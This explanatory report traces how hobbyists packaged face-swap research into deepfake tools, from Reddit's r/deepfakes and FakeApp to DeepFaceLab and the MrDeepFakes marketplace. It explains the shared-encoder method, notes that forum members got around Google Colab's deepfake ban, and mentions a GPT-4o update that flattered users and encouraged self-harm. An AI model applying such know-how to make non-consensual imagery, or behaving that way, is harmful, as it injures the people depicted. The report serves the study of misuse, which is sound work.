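# How hobbyist communities turned generative AI research into tools for misuse

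## What separates a research method from a tool for misuse?

Generative AI is software that produces new pictures, video, sound or text after training on many examples. New methods usually appear first in research papers, which few people outside the field can do much with. Since 2017, though, members of online forums and volunteer programmers have repeatedly turned published methods into software that people without technical skill can use, and some people have used it for sexual abuse, fraud and harassment. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins with two episodes. In December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of fake nude pictures of famous women with a face-swap model, which replaces one person's face with another's. In December 2025, users of the social network X made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, a chatbot from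 Elon Musk's company xAI.

How much harm a method does depends a good deal on who can operate it. By 2019, Face2Face, which changes a person's facial expressions in a video in real time, had existed for three years, but nobody had built an easy product from it. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, thought that this alone made harmful use "vastly less likely". That same year, an app called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The user only had to supply a photograph, and Ding and colleagues put the app's active users at more than 95,000. The comparison isn't clean, since more people wanted fake nudes than altered expressions, but a would-be abuser would still have needed an engineer to use Face2Face.

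### Papers, code and weights

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains deep learning, the method researchers use to build most generative models. A model consists of layers of simple connected units. Developers run examples through the layers, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. In an image model, the early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The weights hold what the training produced, so a person who has them can skip the training. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

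A paper gives its reader an idea and some evidence that it works, but the reader still has to write the program, collect the data and pay for the training. Published code removes the need to write the program, although getting someone else's research software to run still takes work. Published weights remove the need to train the model as well, which matters more for larger models. Independent programmers could develop the small face-swap models of the 2010s themselves, so published code gave them most of what they needed. Few hobbyists could have paid to train Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, so they depended on the release of its weights.

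Open weights are a trained model's parameters, released so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The term is narrower than "open source", because many developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. Developers who publish weights give up control over how the model is used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month. Anyone with the weights can also switch off any filter that came with them, or change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples.

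Even so, open-weight models can differ in how easy they are to abuse, and this can change after release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing a model from a hosting site is a significant barrier to many casual users, although motivated people can still find copies. It also lists benefits of open weights, such as research by people who could never train a large model, adaptation to neglected languages, and work on private data that should not leave the owner's computer.

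### What licences and forks allow

Open-source licences let anyone use a program. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires a licence to allow modified versions and bars it from excluding any person, group or "field of endeavor". According to its annotations, the last rule was meant to encourage businesses to join in by preventing licences that would shut them out, but it also prevents licences from forbidding harmful uses.

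A fork is a copy of a project that other people develop independently. According to the documentation page *Forks* on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, public forks remain if the owner deletes the original public repository, and an active one becomes the new head of the network of copies. The forks also stay public if the owner makes the original private.

Both facts weighed on the developers interviewed for *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022). The eleven participants worked on or used an open-source face-swapping program whose leaders publicly opposed sexual misuse. The leaders had discussed adding a watermark and a filter to block pornographic material, but decided against restrictions. One said anyone could "rip it out again". Another expected users to move to a fork without the filter or the project's rules and moderators.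 One participant disagreed. He thought people who want that kind of pornography mostly don't care how the software works, so a built-in restriction would stop a lot of them and leave only the good programmers. He has a point that the leaders' argument doesn't address, because one programmer can remove a filter in a fork, but casual users benefit only if somebody then makes the fork easy to find and install. Eleven interviews in one unusually scrupulous project aren't enough to establish how often that happens.

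Developers of open-weight models often attach terms that forbid particular uses, which the open-source definition does not allow. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a licence and a user agreement, which Kamachee, Casper and colleagues in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) regard as effectively unenforceable once people have the weights. Such terms also seldom carry over to what other developers build from a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), followed models from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing them, into about 136,000 code repositories. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. They kept licences written for machine learning, with limits on use, in 0.4% of cases. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found a similar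 shift towards more open licences as people derived one model from another. Neither study measured misuse, and most of these developers were presumably building something harmless and had not read the licence.

### Packaging

Packaging is the work that makes a research method usable by people who could not run the original code. It includes interfaces, guides, ready-made data, help and hosting, and research papers rarely describe it. A leader of the project that Widder and colleagues studied said his motive was to take an "impenetrable area of computer science" and make it as accessible as possible. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, packaging turns a "data hazard" into a "product hazard". Data hazards are detailed outputs, such as models and code, that adversaries with some technical ability can use. Product hazards are finished software that adversaries with hardly any technical ability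 can use.

*Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023) gives a rough idea of how much packaging matters. In the study, people with advanced computer skills tried to make a video of a person speaking a sentence chosen by the researchers. Of the 39 participants who could use any tool within a time limit, nine (23.1%) produced a complete fake with sound and picture. Of another 29 who worked with tools the researchers had picked, 17 (58.6%) managed to fit the speech to the video. The two groups faced slightly different tests of success, so the rates aren't exactly comparable. But a much larger share succeeded when the researchers picked the tools, even though picking a tool is about the smallest part of packaging a method for others to use.

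Human examiners recognised every one of those videos as fake. That would defeat a fraudster's purpose, but it may make little difference when the fake is a sexual image. Ding and Suresh argue in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) that obvious fakes, even watermarked ones, still damage the health, reputation and relationships of the people in them. How good a method must be before it becomes dangerous therefore depends on the misuse.

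### Five stages and the lag between them

The path from paper to harm falls into five stages, each of which leaves different traces.

| Stage | Who can use the method | Evidence that can date it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Method published | Researchers who can rebuild it | Date of the preprint or conference paper |
| 2. Working code or weights public | Programmers with suitable hardware | Repository history, upload dates, release announcements |
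| 3. Program usable without coding | Patient computer users | First installer or graphical interface, tutorials, forum posts |
| 4. Hosted service usable by anyone | Anyone with a phone or browser | Archived web pages, app-store listings, advertisements, press reports |
| 5. Mass misuse | Many people without technical skill, who now do harm with it | Counts of users, victims, content or reports |

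Mass misuse means harmful use by many people without technical skill, as shown by counts of one of those four kinds. The lag is the time from the publication of a method to its mass misuse. If t₁ to t₅ are the dates of the five stages, then

lag = t₅ − t₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃) + (t₅ − t₄).

Knowing why a research method took time to become a tool for misuse is more useful than knowing how long it took. Two methods may each take three years, one because its inventors withheld the code and the other because nobody wrote an interface, and a measure that slowed the first might do nothing to slow the second. Synthetic faces are a small example of a delay caused by the lack of an interface. Ovadya and Whittlestone reported in 2019 that people with the right skills had been able to generate fairly convincing faces for well over a year before websites offered them to anyone at a click.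 Makers of fake accounts, who had been using photographs of real people that a reverse image search could expose, could then switch to generated faces.

The intervals were shorter with Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues date the release of its open weights to August 2022 and DreamBooth to September. DreamBooth is a technique for teaching an image model a particular person's appearance from three to five pictures. Volunteers soon added simple interfaces and ready-made workflows. Early misuse had centred on celebrities, but these additions widened the possible targets to anyone with a few photographs online.

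Real cases don't always go through the stages in order. xAI kept Grok's image model closed and offered it as a hosted service, so the company did the packaging itself and the hobbyist stages were skipped. The only meaningful interval in that case is the one from hosted service to mass misuse.

Publication is also easier to date than mass misuse, because a preprint has its date on the first page, while misuse can be dated only when somebody counts it. Casper and colleagues point out that the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track, since people run them on their own machines with no central record. The count usually comes some time after the misuse, so a measured lag between publication and mass misuse is more likely to be too long than too short.

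Misuse also depends on more than access. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a progression in which malicious actors must first know about a capability, then be able to deploy it, and then find that it pays well enough to continue. A voice-cloning program is worth more to a gang that already runs telephone scams, and even more where callers can easily fake their number. These conditions are much harder to date than a software release, and they may explain why a service anyone could use sometimes goes a long time without being abused. Ovadya and Whittlestone also warn of an "access ratchet", by which wider access to a technology generally can't be undone.

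### The system around the model

Even a well-packaged model needs customers, computers and a way to take payment, but Ding and Suresh's 2025 paper defines the "malicious technical ecosystem" fairly narrowly. It consists of open-source face-swapping models and about 200 "nudifying" programs built on them, which let people with no technical skill make sexual images of others within minutes. Ding and Suresh also drew a practical conclusion that still holds. Much of the official advice on preventing such images assumes a general-purpose model that takes typed requests, so it recommends blocking certain words. A nudifying program is built for this one purpose and takes a photograph instead of a typed request, so a word filter has nothing to block.

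The 2026 map by Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian is much wider in scope. They reviewed more than a hundred sources, including court papers, code repositories and investigative journalism, and sorted the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images into 11 categories with five roles. Three categories are used for creation: training datasets, generative models and the interfaces to those models. One covers the channels that distribute the images. Four help people discover the tools and the images: deepfake forums, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores. Two provide infrastructure: developer platforms such as GitHub, and "critical service providers" such as cloud hosts and login services. The last category, payment processors, brings in revenue.

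The model is thus one of 11 categories, and the paper's example of Grok shows why the distinctions matter. On 9 January 2026, X restricted the Grok chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers. Journalists found that people who paid nothing could still reach the same model through other interfaces, Grok's website and mobile app. Legislators have mostly focused on individual offenders, and only five of the 63 state laws in the paper explicitly target technology actors.

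A map of this kind shows where someone could intervene but not where intervening would work, and the authors acknowledge that the links between categories remain largely unstudied. To their knowledge, nobody has established which models run inside the commercial nudifying apps. Kamachee and colleagues describe some of the links for open-weight video models. Developers publish a model on a sharing platform, modifiers download it, adapt it and upload the new version, others adapt that version, and app makers build on the results. Kamachee and colleagues see the developers and the sharing platforms as the bottlenecks.

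### Selection and the meaning of "mass"

A history of this subject includes methods because they were misused. Face2Face would not have been included in 2019, and neither would the many other methods that never left the laboratory or were used only for harmless things. Comparing the misused methods may suggest why some went from publication to misuse faster than others. It can't show how likely the next published method is to be misused, because nobody has counted the methods that weren't. Ovadya and Whittlestone observe that a lack of known victims doesn't prove much either, since a method without them may be years from a usable product or only a weekend's work away.

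The other difficulty is that "mass" has no agreed threshold or unit. Ding and colleagues cite DeepNude's 95,000 active users, 24 million unique visitors to 34 nudifying services in September 2023, 705 million downloads of apps that can undress a person in a picture, and a 2026 report of about 600 affected students at nearly 90 schools. Visitors may only look, people may download an app for some other feature, and the school figure counts only victims whose cases came to light. If 95,000 users are enough, undressing software reached mass misuse in 2019, but a threshold of millions might move the date to 2023 and make the lag four years longer.

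## How did face swapping get from research papers to a desktop program?

Face swapping took about ten months to get from the research paper that apparently inspired it to a Windows program that people could run without writing code. Nobody released such a program in any form during the first nine months. In December 2017, an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" shared some code, and within weeks another user had turned the idea into a desktop application called FakeApp.

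### The papers of 2016 and 2017

Computer scientists had been replacing faces in video for years by then, but with difficulty. One system needed both footage of two people performing similar roles and a lot of guidance from its user, as Korshunova, Shi and colleagues explain in *Fast Face-swap Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

Face2Face, which also dates from 2016, is often mentioned in this history, but it doesn't swap faces. Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2020), in *Face2Face*, the preprint of that work, describe the shape of a face with a formula:

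face shape = average face + (identity part × α) + (expression part × δ)

The 80 numbers in α describe a person's features, and the 76 in δ describe an expression. The program estimates both from ordinary video by adjusting a synthetic face until it matches the frame. It then keeps the α of the person in the video and replaces the δ with one adapted from an actor at a webcam. It fills in the inside of the mouth using a suitable frame from the same person's footage. This gives the person a new expression, but putting an actress into a pornographic film requires replacing the person and keeping the expression.

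Korshunova and colleagues, who worked at Twitter and Ghent University, did swap one person's face for another's. They adapted style transfer, a technique for redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting, by treating pose and expression as the content and identity as the style. They trained one network on about 60 photographs of Nicolas Cage and another on about 60 of Taylor Swift. Each network could then turn other people's faces into that celebrity's in close to real time. Training the sharper version took 12 hours.

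The results had obvious faults. Side views came out worse than frontal ones, perhaps because the internet has fewer photographs of faces from the side. Traces of the original person often remained, and when the researchers gave identity more weight to remove them, they lost the expression too. The method also depended on a network trained to recognise objects, another trained to compare lighting, and an outline of the face that the researchers assumed somebody would supply. They noted that the photographs it needed were easy to collect for people who are often photographed.

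Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, had a more general aim. They worked at NVIDIA, the maker of graphics chips, and wanted a network that could turn one kind of picture into another, such as a satellite photograph into a map, without ever seeing a matching pair. In their system an encoder compresses a picture into a set of numbers called a latent code, and a generator draws a picture from a code. They assumed that matching pictures of the two kinds share one code. To translate a picture x₁, the system therefore uses the encoder for the first kind and the generator for the second:

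x₂ = G₂(E₁(x₁))

If the two kinds of picture are photographs of one woman and photographs of another, this translation is a face swap. The method doesn't need matching pairs, so nobody has to find photographs of the two women making the same expression. Liu and colleagues posted the paper in March 2017 and released their code.

The user "deepfakes" seems to have drawn on this work. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) reports that an NVIDIA paper on unsupervised image translation inspired the user's algorithm. It lists the method of Korshunova and colleagues among the academic ones, and says it is unclear whether anyone used the academic methods directly to make the videos found online. The user mentioned the tools Keras and TensorFlow, according to *Deepfakes*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture. Both are free libraries that spare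 a programmer most of the work of building a neural network.

The most important paper was the one least obviously about face swapping. Its abstract mentions translating face images but doesn't suggest putting one person's face on another's body. A reviewer looking for dangerous research in March 2017 would more likely have picked out Face2Face.

### One encoder and two decoders

The hobbyist method was simpler than NVIDIA's. Liu and colleagues trained six networks, including two discriminators, which tell generated pictures from real ones. Faceswap, the open-source project that grew out of the first code, needs only three, according to Pu and colleagues. Both people share one encoder, E, and each has a separate decoder, D_A or D_B. A decoder does the same job as a generator in the NVIDIA paper. An encoder and decoder that learn together to rebuild their own input form an autoencoder. *Swapped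 Face Detection using Deep Learning and Subjective Assessment* (2019) partly credits autoencoders with making face swaps more automatic and less dependent on experts.

Suppose person A appears in a video and somebody wants to give her B's face. The program first finds and crops the faces in many pictures of both people. It takes a picture x of A and distorts it slightly, which can be written w(x). The encoder turns the distorted picture into a latent code, and D_A tries to draw the original, undistorted picture from that code. Pictures of B go through the same encoder, but D_B redraws them. The program measures how far each drawing is from the original, in the simplest case by the average absolute difference between their pixels:

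L = average over A's pictures of |x − D_A(E(w(x)))| + average over B's pictures of |x − D_B(E(w(x)))|

This is the reconstruction loss, and training consists of adjusting all three networks to make it smaller. Liu and colleagues' reconstruction term also comes down to an absolute difference, though they combine it with several others. During training D_A only ever draws A, and D_B only ever draws B. To make the fake, the program takes a frame x_A from the video and uses the other person's decoder:

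swapped face = D_B(E(x_A))

It then blends the new face into the frame and moves on to the next one.

The expression survives the swap because the code has to record it. D_B was trained only on pictures of B, so it can produce her features without information from the code. It can't do the same for an open mouth or a turned head, which vary from picture to picture, so training pushes the encoder to record those. Because the same encoder processes both people's faces, an open mouth tends to produce a similar code for either person. With two unrelated encoders, the code for A's open mouth might be the one for B's closed eyes.

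Pu and colleagues write that the shared encoder ensures this separation of identity from expression, but that slightly overstates its effect. Nothing in L stops the encoder from using one range of codes for A and another for B. Liu and colleagues warn that sharing parts of a network does not guarantee matching codes, and they relied on the discriminators to bring the codes together. The hobbyists' basic design had no such safeguard. The distortion probably helped, because it trained the decoders to turn a slightly wrong face into the right one, and A's face is in effect another slightly wrong picture of B when it reaches D_B.

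The same design is why the method needs so many pictures. If B never looks to the left in the training pictures, D_B isn't trained to draw her that way. The Register reported in January 2018, in an article reproduced in Zeus News' *FYI*, that a user had to collect hundreds or thousands of pictures of the target and wait several hours for training. Korshunova and colleagues had used only 60, but they had also trained their networks on more than 200,000 photographs of other celebrities, while the hobbyist program could learn from pictures of just two people.

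Video made pictures easier to collect, since a minute of film at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 of them. When a New York Times reporter tried FakeApp on himself, he used several hundred photographs of his own face and a clip from an actor's television appearance, according to an excerpt in Dailymotion's *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too*. Actresses were therefore much easier targets than someone with a few holiday photographs online, although The Register pointed out that a home movie would be enough.

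### From forum to FakeApp

The usual date for the opening of the Reddit forum r/deepfakes is 2 November 2017, given by both Know Your Meme and Timothy Anderson of Stanford University. According to Know Your Meme, the user "deepfakes" opened the forum himself to show his videos. But according to VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), his fans set it up in the weeks after Motherboard, VICE's technology site, discovered him in December. At that point he was posting to an older forum for doctored celebrity pictures.

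The archived posts fit VICE's version better. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta et al., 2023) found none from before 14 December, three days after Motherboard's first article, and put the forum's whole life at about two months. Somebody may have registered the forum in November, with hardly anyone using it until the article came out. The difference matters because FakeApp appeared 67 days after 2 November but only 25 days after the first archived post.

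The code had reached GitHub by 15 December, when a user called joshua-wu posted a copy. Ecosyste.ms' *deepfakes_faceswap*, a catalogue entry for that copy, preserves a message in which "deepfakes" called the code "embarrassingly simple" and not worth keeping secret. The repository is less than nine kilobytes, about the size of a few pages of text. In the same message, "deepfakes" offered a bundle of about 300 megabytes that included training pictures and a trained model. Packaging therefore began with the first release, since newcomers could try the program before collecting any faces of their own.

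Users still had to be comfortable with programming tools. An early guide to the volunteer version, GitHub's *deepfakes_faceswap*, has them set up a programming environment and type separate commands to extract faces, train the model and convert the pictures. The program couldn't process video, so they also had to split a film into stills with other software and rejoin them afterwards.

FakeApp removed most of this work. Know Your Meme dates its announcement to 8 January 2018, while VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) puts it in mid-January. According to its documentation, users could prepare the data, train a model and make the fake without installing Python, the original's programming language, or reading any code. They still needed an NVIDIA graphics card and patience, and they posted many questions on the forum about blurry faces and badly aligned eyebrows.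 The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018) concluded that anyone who could install the application and supply it with pictures could now use the technology.

Its maker, who called himself "deepfakeapp", told Motherboard that users should eventually be able to pick a video, download a ready-trained face from a public library and press one button. Reddit users were already assembling part of that library in a separate forum they opened on 30 January for sharing sets of face pictures.

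It is unclear how closely FakeApp's developer worked with "deepfakes". The Next Web called the two unconnected, but The Register thought they had collaborated to some degree and that FakeApp's algorithms came from "deepfakes". Pu and colleagues could say only that FakeApp was "rumored" to share Faceswap's design.

His account of his motives shifted a little. In January he told The Register that he wanted to bring the technology to people without a technical background. He accepted that some would abuse it, but thought the community's work was mostly creative and positive. In March he told the New York Times that FakeApp had been a creative experiment and that he was chagrined to see the forum use it for ill. The forum had been posting pornography of celebrities since before FakeApp existed, and he said he had joined when it had fewer than 500 people, so he must have known that many of his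 users wanted to make pornography. People also made harmless videos. In late January, one user put Nicolas Cage's face on the comedian Andy Samberg and on Harrison Ford.

| Date | Days since 2 November | Event | Reported membership of r/deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2017 | 0 | Forum opens, on the usual dating | None reported |
| 11 December 2017 | 39 | Motherboard's first article | No figure, but "rather small" according to The Next Web |
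| 15 December 2017 | 43 | First copy of the code on GitHub | None reported |
| 8 January 2018 | 67 | FakeApp announced | None reported |
| About 25 January 2018 | 84 | Press reports on FakeApp | 15,000 (The Next Web) to more than 17,000 (The Register) |
| 7 February 2018 | 97 | Reddit bans the forum | Nearly 90,000 (VICE) |

The Week's *Deepfakes* cites a slightly higher final count from the BBC of more than 91,000. By either count, membership grew at least fivefold in the last two weeks. FakeApp's release alone probably doesn't explain this growth, because the program had already been out for more than two weeks when the forum had 15,000 members. Motherboard published a second, alarmed article on 24 January, and in the following days several large websites banned the videos, which brought more coverage. Some of the new members presumably came to use the program and others to look at the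 videos.

Subscribing takes one click, so 90,000 subscribers are weak evidence of mass misuse. The archive that Timmerman and colleagues collected has posts from only about 1,500 accounts. Even allowing for gaps in the archive, the people making fakes were probably a small minority of the audience.

The first public face-swap code appeared about nine months after the NVIDIA paper. Little stood in a hobbyist's way during that time, since the paper, its code and the libraries were all free, but nobody who wanted to swap faces seems to have realized that image translation could do it. Once the code was public and others could see the results, it took 24 days for someone to build an interface, FakeApp.

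When Reddit closed the forum under a new rule against "involuntary pornography", members were already setting up elsewhere. Reddit banned the separate FakeApp forum nine days later, although a saved copy of that forum's front page consisted mostly of technical discussion and some non-pornographic fakes.

### What the members wrote about

Timmerman and colleagues recovered 1,256 threads from r/deepfakes, and one of the researchers sorted them by subject. Nearly half (618, or 49.2%) were about technical problems and resources, and these drew about half the comments. Another 221 (17.6%) were requests, in which people named someone they wanted to see in a fake or discussed whose body would suit a particular face. Only 53 (4.2%) shared finished fakes, and 40 (3.2%) shared material for making them.

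Technical threads were common but received only 3.6 upvotes on average, compared with 21.6 for threads sharing fakes and 36.3 for the 27 threads on ethics. Of the people who posted, 95% did so no more than ten times. That pattern would fit beginners who came with one problem and left once they had solved it or given up.

These figures come from an incomplete archive. The threads run until early February, but the comments stop in mid-January, before the forum's fastest growth. Timmerman and colleagues retrieved about 4,600 comments, while Reddit's counters recorded roughly 10,000 under the same threads. In about a tenth of the threads, the original post was missing and the title was too vague to classify. Nobody knows how many threads disappeared before they were archived. The losses probably make the forum look more technical than it was, because users and moderators had more reason to delete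 a pornographic video than a question about an error message.

### The descendants of the first code

The copy that joshua-wu posted was last changed on 2 February 2018. Other volunteers had started their own repository, which became Faceswap, because they found the copy neglected. They complained in Faceswap's early guide that even simple faults, such as broken links, went unfixed for days. They named their GitHub account "deepfakes", although the Reddit user of that name did not help run it. They explained that someone else would have taken the name eventually, and that using it would help bring contributors and users together. They offered to hand the project over to him if he ever wanted it.

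From the start, these volunteers saw ease of use as part of the job. They asked ordinary users to be patient while they worked on it, and they set up one repository for improving the model and another where people could help each other run the program. In a later version of the guide on GitHub, they wrote that people outside academia had ignored face swapping because the published code was "confusing and fragmentary". That explanation fits the long quiet after NVIDIA's release, though it also flatters the volunteers, whose own contribution was to tidy up the code. According to Ecosyste.ms, Faceswap has since collected about 52,500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The joshua-wu copy has 3,109.

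Other programmers adapted the code. Pu and colleagues identify DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap-GAN, both from 2018, as forks of Faceswap, and name two more programs, Dfaker and MyFakeApp, with the same underlying networks. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that Deeptrace, a company that searched the open web for deepfake tools, traced most amateur deepfakes to code in eight GitHub repositories. Deeptrace left academic tools out of its search because researchers kept their code private. One of them, Siwei Lyu, told the magazine that his group never published its code because doing so was too dangerous. Amateurs already had a method that worked, though withholding academic code may have kept newer methods out of circulation.

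DeepFaceLab became the most prominent of the descendants. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) described its design in a research paper, *DeepFaceLab*, although seven of the eleven authors gave their affiliation as "Freelancer". They credit the first deepfakes program with a complete production process but call its results poor. One of their two main designs keeps the shared encoder and the separate decoders, while the other carries over the original scene's lighting better. They also changed the reconstruction loss to combine squared pixel differences, which give a clearer picture, with a measure of structural similarity, which helps the model learn the general form of a face faster.

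Much of the paper is about convenience. Petrov and colleagues wanted the program to handle the difficult choices so that a user only had to supply two videos, and they compare it to a point-and-shoot camera. It could run on a graphics card with two gigabytes of memory. They present the program as a contribution to defence, arguing that the public should know what a good fake looks like and that detection researchers need realistic examples. Those researchers don't seem to have used it very widely. Petrov and colleagues say that their methods contributed to the data for a large detection contest run by Facebook and Microsoft, but Pu and colleagues found DeepFaceLab in none of the research datasets they examined, including the one from that contest.

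DeepFaceLab was clearly popular among hobbyists, but it is hard to say how popular. Its website claimed that more than 95% of all deepfake videos were made with it. Pu and colleagues collected 1,062 face-swap videos from YouTube in early 2020 and searched the titles and descriptions for the name of the software used. They found a name for 241 videos, and it was DeepFaceLab for 94.2% of them. That is close to the website's figure, but the 241 videos are only about a fifth of the sample, and creators who credit their software may not be typical. The study also excluded pornography, so it can't establish which program most abusers used.

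## What work did the forums do, and could developers withhold their help?

After Reddit closed r/deepfakes in February 2018, part of its community regrouped at MrDeepFakes, a website for sexual deepfakes that opened that month and ran until May 2025. The site had one part for watching videos and a forum for people who wanted to make or buy them. More than half of the forum's threads were in the section on making videos, where members did the work that face-swapping programs left to their users: they gathered pictures, fixed errors, wrote instructions and looked for computers powerful enough to train a model.

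The developers of one face-swapping program tried to discourage sexual use by refusing to help with it. Anyone they turned away could ask on MrDeepFakes and usually got an answer within hours.

### The size of the site

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, collected MrDeepFakes's public pages in October and November 2023. They recorded titles, descriptions and view counts but downloaded no videos. They found 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Uploaders had named the person shown in over 90% of the videos, which gave the researchers a list of 3,803 people.

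They then looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, and 95.3% of them were women. The site's rules allowed only celebrities and set a minimum number of social media followers, but 271 of the 1,942 (14%) fell far short of that minimum, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, most of them little known outside the country.

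Far fewer people made the videos than watched them. Only 1,880 accounts had uploaded any, and 657 of those had uploaded more than 95% of the total. The forum had about 611,000 public profiles, but anyone could open one without confirming an email address. By late 2023, free face-swapping programs had existed for more than five years, and sexual deepfakes had a mass audience and thousands of victims, but on this site at least, relatively few people were making them.

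### Help, guides and face data

Troubleshooting accounted for 3,137 (50.1%) of the 6,259 threads that Han and colleagues found in the sections on sexual deepfake videos. Timmerman and colleagues, whose data from the site end in August 2021, classed 42% of all threads and 60% of comments as technical. These shares are close to the one for r/deepfakes, so the topics of conversation changed little with the move to a site devoted to pornography.

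Many of the people asking were beginners. Accounts less than 45 days old opened 39.3% of the question threads. Some regulars also sold private lessons, which gave them a commercial reason to be patient with beginners. Beginners had few other places to get help. Timmerman and colleagues searched for DeepFaceLab on Stack Overflow, the main question-and-answer site for programmers, and found 15 questions, six of which had answers.

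Moderators and experienced members also wrote guides. By late 2023 the main guide to DeepFaceLab had two million views, and many people reached it without looking for pornography. Timmerman and colleagues sampled 30 deepfake tutorials on YouTube and found that 56.7% linked to the GitHub page of DeepFaceLab or of its sister program for live video. The tutorials that mentioned these programs had 86.6% of the sample's views. DeepFaceLab's GitHub page linked to MrDeepFakes eight times. Vice's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’* described the same route in 2022, starting from the YouTube channel of the artist who made a famous series of fake Tom Cruise videos.

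A good face swap also needed several thousand pictures of the target, which somebody had to crop and clean. Members called these collections facesets. Han and colleagues found 711 threads about sharing them, only two of which involved payment. Timmerman and colleagues counted facesets for 455 people, 313 of them women. About a fifth were politicians, business executives, journalists or religious figures, but those threads drew fewer views than threads about entertainers.

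Members were much less generous when someone asked for a set that didn't exist yet. The figures that Han and colleagues give for different kinds of request show how far the free help went:

| What members asked for | Threads | Share with a reply | Median wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical help | 3,256 | 80.6% | 3.4 hours |
| A video, for payment | 830 | 94.7% | 16 hours |
| A video, for free | 411 | 72.9% | 5 days |
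| A new faceset | 326 | 39.6% (8% got a link to files) | Not reported |

The reply rate for paid videos somewhat overstates how responsive sellers were, because one of them answered 531 requests and the busiest sellers tended to post the same few words each time. Still, members were generally willing to answer a question or give away something they had already made, but they seldom did long, dull work for a stranger without pay. Han and colleagues suspect that the labour involved explains the low success rate for new facesets.

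Training a model also took a powerful graphics card, and members complained about the price of the cards and the electricity. Many borrowed computing power instead. The service they linked to most was Google Colab, which lets people run programs on Google's machines, partly for free. In 2019, one member reported that a job that took a day at home took an hour on Colab.

Google banned the training of deepfakes on Colab in May 2022. Within about a month, some forum members were reporting interruptions, and others had posted ways around the ban that required no programming. By July 2024, some people could still use the service while others got errors. Han and colleagues judge that such bans make deepfakes considerably more expensive to create, perhaps enough to put off people with little money or skill, but don't end abuse. They base this on what members wrote and didn't measure how many gave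 up.

### Paid commissions

People who couldn't make a video themselves, or didn't want to, could pay someone else to do it. Paid requests had been rare on Reddit, where Timmerman and colleagues found about seven a month. In August 2021, MrDeepFakes members opened 70 threads in the site's section for paid requests. Of all requests on the site, paid and free, 98.5% were for sexual material.

The average price that sellers advertised was $87.50, according to Han and colleagues. The figure rests on only 58 posts, because buyers and sellers mostly negotiated in private, and an advertised price doesn't show that a sale took place. Prices ran from $1 to $1,500, but the top figure was a moderator's suggestion of the least a special-effects professional would charge for a scene that the moderator thought AI could not produce. Moderators also warned buyers that anything under about $50 would be poor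 work, although at least one of them sold videos and so had an interest in saying this.

Because the software was free, even a rough average price shows what buyers would pay for the time and skill it still required. They could get a lower price by supplying their own faceset, and they offered more for awkward camera angles or for a male target, since members had collected less material on men. One community leader wrote that AI had made fakes easier to produce and therefore harder to make money from. If so, prices were falling as the software became easier to use, but Han and colleagues had too few public prices to check this.

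They also read 263 of the paid requests closely. Nearly a quarter included sexual remarks about the target. A few buyers wanted to humble or punish a woman, and one hoped the result would look painful. In 7% of requests, the buyer presented the order as a favour to the community, and in ten, as a work of art.

Eight buyers said that their target was not a celebrity, which broke the forum's rules. One asked for a video of a person he described as his partner. He later thanked the seller for an excellent result, made within a week from a few photographs, and the moderators left the thread up. A skilled seller could therefore target a private person for a buyer who had no technical ability and very few pictures.

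### How closely members followed research

Han and colleagues extracted 936 GitHub links from the forum, which led to 141 different code repositories. Sixty of the repositories belonged to 43 academic papers. Thirteen of these papers came from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and the remaining 30 from 21 other conferences and journals. Six of the papers had appeared in 2023, the year the researchers collected their data. The researchers conclude that the community follows cutting-edge research.

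Some members evidently did, and they passed on new work within months of its publication, whereas hobbyists had overlooked the NVIDIA paper for most of 2017.

A link is weak evidence of use, though, because a member who posts one may never have run the code. The count also includes the hobbyists' own software. DeepFaceLab has a paper, and members linked to its repository 203 times, so it probably accounts for about half of the 400 or so links to research code. One of the six papers from 2023 was the journal version of the DeepFaceLab paper, which its developers had first posted in 2020. Members made most of their videos with DeepFaceLab or Faceswap, and both grew out of the shared-encoder code of 2017. Members discussed recent papers, but the standard guides taught a much older method.

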